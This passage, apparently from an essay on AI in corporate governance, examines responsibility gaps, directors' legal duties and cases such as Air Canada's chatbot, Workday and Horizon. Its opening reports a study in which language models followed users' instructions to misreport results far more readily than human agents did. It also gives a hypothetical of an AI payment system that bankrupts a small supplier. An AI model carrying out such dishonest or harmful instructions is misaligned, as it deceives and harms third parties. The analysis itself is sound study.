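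The design of the dial probably makes the drop in honesty, to 15%, look larger than it was. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14% would have looked honest. I doubt that people did choose at random. This objection applies less to the result for written rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. A quarter of participants cheated even though they had to write out the false numbers themselves.

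Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a later study about reporting income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

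The agents themselves differed much more. When told to be completely dishonest, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two games, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game, where GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

For an executive, the difference in obedience may matter more than the dial. Suppose falsifying the accounts requires the help of three subordinates, each of whom would go along with it 40% of the time. If they decide independently, all three agree only about 6% of the time. Under the same assumption, three AI agents would all comply 22% of the time if each obeys 60% of the time, and 86% of the time if each obeys 95% of the time. Real employees don't decide independently, since they fear for their jobs and copy each other, so human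 resistance is weaker than this suggests. But a company that automates its finance department still loses some of the people who might have refused.

The participants were online volunteers playing for cents, whereas executives risk their careers when they cheat. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. A reminder about fairness and integrity did little to change most models' behavior. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, added at the end of the user's instructions. A board could similarly write specific prohibitions into a system's instructions, such as never recording a sale before delivery, and make sure that executives cannot remove them. It should be especially wary of giving a system only a profit target, because directors can set one without considering how the system will meet it.

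### Experts, firms and machines

Boards have always handed work to others whose methods they don't fully understand. They let actuaries value pension promises and engineers decide whether a dam is safe. This gives the case for AI an argument from precedent:

1. A board may rightly let an expert decide a matter that the expert understands better, even if the directors could not follow all the reasoning.
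2. An AI system that decides better than the board is like such an expert in every way that matters.
3. So a board may rightly let the system decide.

The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson would extend the precedent to the board. In *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), they propose letting shareholders elect a firm, which they call a board service provider, in place of individual directors. Such a firm could employ full-time specialists and spread their cost over many clients. It would also have more to lose than a part-time director, since one scandal could damage its whole business. The law would have to change where it now requires human directors.

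The proposal to let firms serve as boards undermines one objection to AI boards. If a firm can serve as a board, a director need not be human, have a conscience of its own or stay the same from year to year, since a firm's staff come and go. Comparing AI with experts also answers the complaint that nobody understands how AI reaches its conclusions. Few directors could check an actuary's model, but nobody thinks they should value the pension scheme themselves.

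Premise 2 fails, though, because directors trust experts for more than their accuracy. An actuary can lose her licence, and she can resign if the chief executive wants a more convenient number. She usually knows when a question is outside her field and says so. The board also asks her something narrow, such as what the pensions will cost, and decides for itself whether to close the scheme. A board service provider takes on much broader questions, but it has capital, a reputation and employees whom a court can question, none of which an AI system has of its own.

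A supplier could offer to serve as a company's board, use an AI system to make nearly every decision, and agree to pay for any breach of duty. Shareholders could then sue the supplier and vote it out. This comes close to the transfer of responsibility that List wants, but *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* doubts that such agreements can close the responsibility gap unless there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Although a contract can transfer a debt, it can't make someone blameworthy for a decision they had no part in. The supplier would deserve blame for choosing a bad system or ignoring warnings about it, but perhaps for nothing else.

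### Conditions borrowed from public agencies

Governments have long given power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law, which controls how Congress delegates to expert agencies. Congress and the courts often cannot judge an agency's technical decisions, and the agency may drift from its purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but a company board that delegates to a better decision-maker has the same two problems.

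Consider the manufacturer that lets a system complete acquisitions below $20 million. Administrative law suggests several conditions for doing this legitimately:

- **A clear purpose.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. "Create value" would be too vague for the system. "Buy suppliers whose parts we already use, if the purchase should pay for itself within six years" would give reviewers something to check.
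- **Reserved matters.** Congress has to be extremely explicit if it wants an agency to decide a question of major importance. The board could likewise require its own approval for any purchase that would take the company into a new industry, however small the price.
- **No power to interpret its own limits.** The Supreme Court has ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes that empower them. If the system wants to buy one business in three parts for $18 million each, the board should decide whether that counts as a single $54 million purchase.
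- **Real reasons.** Agencies must give the reasons they actually acted on, not plausible ones they thought of later. The system should record its grounds before it buys anything. Directors who could not redo its analysis can still check whether it took account of the pension report.
- **A hearing for those affected.** American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. A company can't announce every takeover in advance without raising the price, but it could let employees and managers comment on the system's general policy, and require answers to their objections.

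Caputo offers these lessons as a starting point. The analogy is weakest on who reviews the decisions. American voters elect Congress, and courts independent of both Congress and the agency can overturn what the agency does. In a company, the same board writes the system's instructions and reviews its decisions, and courts rarely overrule the board. Shareholders elect the board, but in many countries employees do not, although they may lose their jobs after a bad acquisition. A supervisory board with employee representatives is closer to the public model, because some of the people reviewing the system's decisions would be chosen by people those decisions affect.

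## Who is responsible when an automated decision does harm?

Suppose a manufacturer's board lets an AI system decide when to pay the company's suppliers, with the goal of keeping as much cash in the business as possible. The system learns that small suppliers with only one big customer rarely complain about late payment, so it pays them last. Eight months later one of them, a family firm with 30 employees, runs out of money and closes. Nobody at the manufacturer chose this firm or decided to pay weak suppliers late, but the supplier's owner still wants to know who is responsible.

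Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if two conditions are met. The person must have had control, meaning that the outcome depended on what they did and they could have acted differently. They must also have known what they were doing, or been able to find out. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who thought that force and ignorance could excuse people. But he did not excuse ignorance that people brought on themselves, and he cited laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders. Similarly, a treasurer who cancelled the monthly report on late payments can't use his ignorance of them as an excuse.

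### Machines that learn

Normally, whoever makes or operates a machine answers for what it does. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this practice breaks down when machines learn. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave.
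3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Premise 2 depends on how people build such machines. A programmer writes out each step of an ordinary program, so if it pays weak suppliers last, somebody wrote that rule. With a neural network, the programmer chooses the structure and training data, and the rule emerges from training without anyone writing it. Matthias thought programmers were gradually giving up control in this way, until they were more like creators of an organism than writers of instructions. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. His description fits today's language models better than it fitted most software in 2004.

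However, the directors can be responsible without knowing exactly who will be harmed. Suppose the payment system makes 20,000 decisions a year and one in 10,000 seriously harms a supplier. The directors can't predict which supplier will suffer, but the chance that at least one will in a given year is about 86%. Similarly, we blame the owner of a large, badly trained dog when it bites someone, even if he couldn't have predicted whom. If the directors knew these odds, or could have learned them by testing the system, they are responsible for running the risk.

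Matthias's choice between giving up learning machines and accepting a responsibility gap is also much less stark for a single company than for a whole society. The manufacturer could do without the system and pay its bills in the order they arrive. A board that adopts a system it cannot predict has exercised control in adopting it, and people can ask whether its reasons were good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This is more plausible than the all-or-nothing version. It still leaves a gap when a careful board tests and monitors a system that nevertheless causes a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect. Such cases probably occur, but a company that did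 no testing cannot claim that its case is one of them.

### What can go missing besides blame

The supplier's owner may want several things from the manufacturer and could get some without the others. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore distinguish four responsibility gaps. Matthias was mainly describing a *culpability gap*, in which people cannot fairly blame anyone for the harm.

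In a *moral accountability gap*, people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. If the treasurer can only tell the supplier's owner that the system put the invoice at the bottom, he can't explain the delay, whoever is to blame. This gap can occur without the culpability gap, and vice versa. The system's records might fully explain why each payment was delayed, even though nobody could have foreseen what it did. Or the treasurer might be plainly at fault for ignoring complaints, while nobody can work out why the system delayed this supplier's payment.

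A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from officials who use AI to exercise public power. A private manufacturer owes the public less explanation than a government department does, but many companies fall between the two, including state-owned companies and private firms that run prisons or water supplies.

The *active responsibility gap* concerns preventing future harm. The people who design and use a system may not realise that this is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. The engineer assumes the treasurer is watching the suppliers, and the treasurer assumes the engineer built in a safeguard. A company can do more about this gap than about the others, because it can assign the job before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for meaningful human control, which means that a system responds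 to human reasons and somebody who understands it can answer for what it does.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a further problem, the *retribution gap*. When something terrible happens, people look for someone who deserves punishment. Danaher argued that as robots cause more of the harm, people will keep looking, but neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment. He feared that people would then punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. This problem would shrink if people cared less about retribution, and Danaher noted that critics of retributive punishment might see the gap as an opportunity. Compensation doesn't close the gap, because the owner might still want somebody to lose their job even if the manufacturer covered all his losses.

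### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that Matthias and many of his readers have too rigid an idea of responsibility. People hold each other responsible in many ways, such as criticising someone's character, demanding reasons or imposing penalties, and when one response doesn't fit the case, another often will. The owner can't blame the treasurer for choosing to ruin him, but he can demand to know why the company used such a system at all. Tigard thinks this practice can even extend to the machines.

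He is right that there is nearly always someone to question. But restricting or retraining a payment system is a repair, and calling it a way of holding the system responsible may only hide that the owner wanted something else. The flexibility could also suit the company, which would choose the mildest response people accept.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) take a more limited position, arguing that a responsibility gap exists only if it seems right to hold somebody responsible and nobody qualifies. They argue that everyday ideas about responsibility already deal with most supposed gaps. Often somebody took an unreasonable risk and should answer for it. If nobody did, the harm may have been an accident, like a fire started by lightning, in which case we should expect nobody to be to blame.

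This works well for one accident, but less well for a policy that produces accidents. Imagine that the manufacturer's clerks used to ruin ten small suppliers a year through carelessness, and that someone deserved the blame each time. The new system ruins five a year, and nobody deserves the blame for any of them. If only the suppliers' safety matters, the board has done well. But a supplier who is about to go under can no longer shame anyone into paying, and nobody's reputation at the company suffers if the number rises to eight. A board that gives up this pressure has to replace it, for example with a director who reviews every supplier's failure.

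### Blaming the company

Another way to fill the gap is to hold the manufacturer itself responsible. Philip Pettit, whose idea of "conversable" companies came up in List's argument about AI, makes the fullest case for this in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). His conditions for responsibility are much like List's and face the same objection, that a company's judgements are really those of its members. Pettit replies with a voting puzzle that can be adapted to the payment system.

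Three directors have agreed to adopt any tool that is legal, saves money and is safe for suppliers. They vote on each condition separately:

| | Legal? | Saves money? | Safe for suppliers? | Would adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, most directors think the tool meets it, so the board adopts the tool under its own rule, although every director would have rejected it. If a supplier then fails, each director can truthfully say they thought the tool was a bad idea. Pettit would hold the company responsible for a judgement that none of its members held. He adds that if people refused to hold groups responsible, anyone who wanted to avoid blame could organise a group so that no individual was ever to blame.

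The puzzle shows that a company's judgement can differ from its directors', but it doesn't absolve the directors of responsibility. They chose the voting rule, and any of them could have pointed out the absurd result before the meeting ended. Pettit also holds members responsible for how they set up the group and for what they do in its name, so in his view the company's responsibility adds to theirs.

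In practice, blaming the company often replaces blaming individuals. A company can pay a settlement without anyone establishing who did what, and the cost falls on shareholders, as some of it did at Krafton. If paying suppliers late earns the treasurer a $50,000 bonus and the company later pays a $5 million fine, the treasurer still profits. Company law sometimes makes directors pay personally, but an injured supplier usually has a claim only against the company. Blaming the company therefore gets the supplier's owner his money, and perhaps an explanation, but not retribution. Individuals escape blame unless someone with access to the company's records investigates them.

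### When responsible people are hard to find

A true responsibility gap exists only if nobody had enough control and knowledge to be responsible for the harm. More often somebody did, but outsiders either cannot identify them or blame someone else.

Helen Nissenbaum described one reason for this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and they may all feel innocent. She called this the problem of "many hands", a phrase from political theory. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programmers made errors, the designers removed a mechanical safeguard that would have caught them, and the manufacturer dismissed early reports of injuries. No single mistake explains the overdoses, but several people had enough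 knowledge and control to prevent some of them. An investigator could identify those people, which would be impossible in Matthias's gap. Nissenbaum also observed that people accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) use the term "agency laundering" for handing a decision to a technology in a way that obscures one's own responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account. One of their examples is Facebook, whose software had generated categories that let advertisers reach people who described themselves in antisemitic terms. Facebook had designed the process and made money from it, but attributing the categories to an algorithm made it seem that no one was responsible for them. The manufacturer's treasurer would launder his agency if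 he told suppliers that "the system sets the payment dates" when he had chosen its target and knew where the savings would come from. He would not be doing so if he used the same system and openly defended the target.

Describing software as if it understood and chose things makes it easier for people to shift responsibility onto it. Some chatbots, for example, display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer. Legal scholars have warned that attributing agency to AI can obscure the human choices behind its design and use, and so make a company's power harder to challenge. They are also wary of comparing AI systems to companies, which are legal persons without minds of their own. The law requires a company to have human directors who owe it duties, to appear on a public register and to meet reporting requirements. Making an AI system a legal person without any of these safeguards would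 mostly give people another way to avoid responsibility.

People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that workers near an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame to protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. She discusses the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for which operators received much of the blame. A light in the control room had suggested to them that a valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. At the manufacturer, a clerk who clicks "approve" on 400 payments a day would probably take the blame, although the manager who set that workload had far more control over whether anyone would notice a struggling supplier.

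### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to the website's chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to another page, where the policy was that Air Canada gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund, but the airline refused it. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

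Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada said it would comply. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

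Air Canada controlled the chatbot, which it had put on its site and could correct or remove. Probably nobody there knew what the chatbot would tell Moffatt, but the airline knew its own refund policy and could have tested the chatbot on it before customers used it. Air Canada also paid Moffatt. So there was no responsibility gap, although the airline tried to create one by treating the chatbot as a separate party.

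Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know, because the duty to take reasonable care applied whether the chatbot was a learning system or a list of stored answers. He also didn't ask which manager had approved it. That question hardly matters when $650 is at stake, but it would matter a great deal if a chatbot had given fatal medical advice.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

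According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who identifies as having anxiety and depression. He says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. In 2023 he sued Workday in *Mobley v Workday*, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday supplied the software but was not the employer for any of these jobs.

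Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions and says that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). Those customers could reply that they bought the software because they couldn't read every application, and that they can't see how it ranks people. If a court accepted both answers, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue.

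Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but has so far allowed claims of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. This form of liability avoids the culpability gap because the applicants don't have to find a person with a bad motive. Lin also let them argue that Workday (the company, not its software) was the employers' "agent" in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that she based the ruling partly on a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

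In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, she found that they had substantially alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. More than 15,000 people have joined, and the applicants have since asked her to certify a much larger class action. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law.

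On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective of job applicants. It argues that the applicants cannot show it used the tools on all of them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent...* adds that more than 11,500 organisations use the software for various business functions, and that Workday says most customers have never used its skills-matching feature. The hearing on the class action is due in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

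Control is therefore divided between Workday, which designs the tools, and employers, which choose whether to use them and whom to hire. But a supplier may know much more than any one employer about whether its tools are fair. An employer might have 100 applicants over 40 and 100 younger ones, and its software might recommend 16 of the older group and 20 of the younger. If the software were fair, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the younger group about a quarter of the time, so the employer would have little reason to worry. If 1,000 employers had the same result, the software would have recommended 16,000 of 100,000 older applicants and 20,000 of 100,000 younger ones, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation. Only someone who can combine the employers' figures could see this, and a supplier is in the best position to do so.

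The supplier would then know enough to investigate, even if it could not have predicted a single rejection. Older applicants might be less qualified on average for these jobs, and the combined figures could mislead if employers set the software up differently. But the example undermines the claim that nobody can know what a learning system does, because people can measure its behaviour after a year of use even if they could not predict it. They become more responsible the longer they choose not to measure it. Workday says that it looks only at qualifications and rigorously tests its products for bias.

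If the allegations are true, the applicants have borne the harm so far by missing out on jobs. Many would never know, because employers rarely tell people that software screened them. They also can't count on the government to bring the case for them. The federal employment agency supported Mobley early on, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws.

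### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office scandal in Britain involved Horizon, ordinary accounting software with no machine learning. The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing it in branches in about September 1999. Independent postmasters ran most of these branches under contracts that made them answerable for missing money. Because of errors, Horizon sometimes showed losses that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that postmasters repay them, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

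In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, now part of Fujitsu, had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. The public inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was also satisfied that a number of "senior, and not so senior" Post Office employees knew this or should have known it, although many witnesses were very reluctant to accept it. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived, but for all practical purposes the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

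The Post Office and Fujitsu also had nearly all the control. The Post Office chose to prosecute and could have stopped at any time. Fujitsu maintained the software and, as the High Court found in 2019, could change a branch's records without the postmaster knowing. Postmasters could do little more than enter transactions and ring a helpline. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, so an accused postmaster had to cast doubt on a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could properly inspect.

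The postmasters were an unusually clear example of a moral crumple zone, since they took the blame for the software's errors and some went to prison for them. Many hands were also involved, including programmers, investigators, lawyers, executives and the ministers who oversaw the company. But their number does not explain why the Post Office went on accusing postmasters for so long after some of them knew about the errors. By presenting Horizon's figures as plain fact, the Post Office made a series of human decisions to accuse people look like the results of a calculation, which is close to agency laundering.

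Williams blames institutions and a number of individuals for "wholly unacceptable behaviour". He explains that the phrase is a condemnation and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone committed a crime or would be liable in a civil court, since the law bars a public inquiry from deciding either. He doesn't say in his first volume which senior people knew what. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the inquiry's topics, which include what executives knew and when, and the government's role as the company's shareholder. Williams has left the evidence on leadership to later volumes. In November 2026 these were still unpublished, and the inquiry was giving those it criticises an opportunity to respond.

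The harm fell first on the postmasters, who lost savings, homes, health and freedom. The public has since paid for their compensation, because the government owns the Post Office and funds the schemes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives a total of about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. That is roughly £120,000 per claimant, or £25 from every person in the country. Fujitsu has been much slower to contribute. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

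Individuals have faced few consequences. Rowe reports that by late 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. The police had earlier expected to have their files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028 if they had 210 investigators, but they had only 135.

Pettit's approach has only partly worked here. The Post Office has accepted responsibility as an institution. Its chair, Nigel Railton, who joined only in 2024, apologised on its behalf in *We apologise unreservedly*. A company can answer for what it did long after the people who did it have left, which helps the victims. But the apology and compensation can also come many years before anyone has established which individuals were to blame.

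The Horizon case is evidence against the view that learning machines are the main threat to responsibility. The software was ordinary, people had control and knowledge, and hundreds of innocent people were still convicted. But a learning system could have made things worse. When the postmasters reached the High Court, experts could examine Horizon's records of known errors and trace how particular bugs had produced false losses. If Horizon had been a neural network, the Post Office might have said, truthfully, that nobody could explain why it reported a shortfall in a particular branch. The postmasters would have had to rely on the pattern of their complaints, and for years none of them could know how many others were making the same complaint.

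## What does company law require of human directors?

Company law is meant to prevent some of these problems by putting identifiable people in charge. In most countries at least some directors must be human, and courts expect directors to use their own judgement. Legislatures wrote nearly all of these rules before directors could consult chatbots about business decisions, so lawyers now have to work out how far the rules restrict the use of AI in governance.

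### Who may be a director

Section 201B of Australia's Corporations Act allows only individuals aged 18 or over to be directors. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a "natural person". An AI system meets neither requirement. Kazakhstan has a similar rule, which SKAI's appointment seems to break.

British law is less strict, requiring at least one human director but allowing the others to be companies. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but ministers had not brought it into force ten years later. An AI system can't be a director of a British company, since it is neither a human being nor a company. But one company could sit on another's board and vote however its software recommended. The company using the software would have a human director too, but that person would owe duties mainly to it, not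 to the company on whose board it sat.

In the United States, Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and explicitly bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends on 31 December 2026. Such a ban would change little for corporate directors, who generally have to be human already. It would matter more for the managers of limited liability companies, because many states don't require them to be human.

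An AI system might also control a board without having a seat on it. Australian and British law impose directors' duties on "shadow directors", people who were never appointed as directors but whose instructions or wishes the board habitually follows. Bell concludes that a chatbot cannot be a shadow director in Australia because it is not a legal person, though he asks why something with the same influence should escape the same standards. The chatbot's supplier, as a company, could in principle be a shadow director, but it would be hard to prove that a board was following the supplier's wishes if nobody at the supplier knew what the chatbot had recommended. The case would be stronger if the supplier had configured the chatbot to favour its own services.

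### Companies without members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way round the requirement for human control. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. The steps are:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
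3. The founder transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves an LLC with no members.

The software still has no rights of its own, but it determines what the LLC does, and the LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after about 90 days without members. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule.

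Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible, but was alarmed because criminals could use them and there would be nobody to imprison. He doubted that states would stop them, because states compete for registration fees and a company banned in one state could move to another.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, replied in 2019 that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures let an LLC survive briefly without members so that, for example, a family business does not collapse when its only owner dies. It would be strange for a court to treat this grace period as permission for a company that nobody owns. No court seems to have ruled on the point, so a founder who tried to create one would risk the property in step 3.

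Even if Bayern is right, his method wouldn't give an ordinary Delaware corporation an AI board, because shareholders must still elect human directors. But a memberless LLC would be a legal person, unlike the software that runs it, and that matters when a board wants to delegate.

### Delegating to a system, a manager or a supplier

The manufacturer's board in the earlier example wants a system to complete acquisitions below $20 million. In Australia, section 198D of the Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers only to persons, which is why Bell thinks they cannot delegate to AI. If the system still bought a business for $12 million, the seller could probably enforce the contract, because the law protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Section 190 excuses directors for what a delegate does only if they delegated under section 198D, and these directors had not.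 They would have to defend the purchase as their own decision, although none of them had considered it.

The board could instead delegate the power to its head of acquisitions, who then uses the system. As with any delegate, the directors answer for her mistakes unless they reasonably and in good faith believed her to be reliable and competent, after any inquiry the circumstances called for. Bell asks whether this means competent at buying companies, at using AI, or both. Both seems the sensible answer, since even a superb negotiator can't be relied on to buy companies if she uses a chatbot for every deal and believes everything it tells her. The circumstances also call for an inquiry if the directors learn of a warning sign, such as her approving nine purchases in one afternoon. In *Daniels v Anderson* (1995), Australian judges adopted an older American comparison between a director who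 misses misconduct because he isn't looking and a sentry asleep at his post.

Bell proposes that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI to prepare a report or recommendation, how they checked the results, and whether they consider them reliable. This would help directors show that their trust was reasonable. The disclosures will stop helping fairly soon if every board paper carries the same statement that "management has verified all AI-generated content".

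A board could also delegate to the AI supplier, which, as a company, counts as a person under Australian law. This would satisfy the wording of section 198D, even if the supplier's staff only kept the software running. Bell's question about the manager applies here too. If the software makes every decision, a court might treat the arrangement as a delegation to the AI itself. A court that considered only the formal delegate would allow a board to delegate to a memberless LLC powers that it could not delegate to the software running that LLC.

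### Relying on an answer

Most directors who use AI don't want to delegate anything. They ask a question, read the answer and vote. Under section 189, an Australian court presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable if it came from one of four sources:

- an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent;
- a professional adviser or expert, on a matter within that person's competence;
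- another director or officer, on a matter within their authority;
- a board committee on which the director did not serve.

A chatbot fits none of the four descriptions, so a director who consults one directly gets no presumption. A finance chief who used a chatbot to write a valuation still counts as an officer, so directors may qualify for the presumption if they assess the valuation independently and in good faith.

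Bell asks how directors can assess advice when nobody can see how the system reached it. They can examine the advice itself, as they would an actuary's. If the valuation assumes that 90% of customers will renew, for example, they can read the largest contracts to see whether that is realistic. This works when the advice includes reasons and figures, but directors have nothing to assess if the system gives only a score, such as 83 out of 100 for the acquisition.

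A director who loses the presumption can still win the case. Directors rely on newspapers and market data every day without it, and nobody thinks this is a breach of duty. A director who relied on a chatbot would have to persuade the court that a reasonable director might have done the same. That would be easy if the director had asked for the date of a competitor's annual meeting, but much harder if they had asked whether the competitor was worth $400 million.

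Delaware's section 141(e) has a similar structure. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, employees and board committees, or on any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom they reasonably believe to be an expert on the matter. A chatbot is again not on the list. But section 141(e) also covers the company's records, so it may protect directors who rely on some AI output. Directors can presumably rely on a sales ledger kept by software, for example. A judge would probably not treat a chatbot's opinion of an acquisition as a record just because the company saved it in the same database.

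Relying on human advisers doesn't always protect directors either. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. The court held that section 141(e) did not protect them because the talk was not an informed report on which they could rely. A director who asks a chatbot for a two-minute summary of a merger today would have more detail than the Trans Union board had, but would not obviously have a better defence.

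In South Africa, section 76 of the Companies Act 2008 entitles directors to rely on employees, on lawyers, accountants and other "professional persons" retained by the company, and on board committees. AI is none of these, so that entitlement does not cover a director who follows its advice. But the list arguably only defines when reliance is automatically acceptable, and does not forbid consulting other sources. The same section protects directors who took reasonably diligent steps to inform themselves and had a rational basis for their decision, and using AI could well be one of those steps. On this view, South African directors may use AI as a source but cannot shift responsibility to it as they partly can to an accountant.

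In all three places, then, a director who adopts an AI system's answer is in roughly the same position as one who thought of it alone. British law reaches a similar result more directly by requiring each director to exercise independent judgement. In an English case about companies linked to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, a judge held that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle them into giving up their responsibilities entirely. Bell thinks AI can bamboozle people too, because its answers sound so confident.

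### The Star casino case

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came from a case about money laundering. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued eleven directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. Star's largest "junket", a business that brings in wealthy gamblers, was Suncity. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity grew from about 2.1 billion Australian dollars in 2017 to 5.9 billion in 2019, and Star kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and disguised this in misleading statements to its own bank. Customers obtained more than 900 million dollars with these cards between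 2013 and 2019.

In March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and its former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, counts four proven breaches out of seven alleged against Bekier, and all three alleged against Martin. Bekier's breaches included failing to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's defences against money laundering. Martin had failed to inform the board properly and had been involved in misleading the bank. Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial. Lee cleared all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC chose not to appeal.

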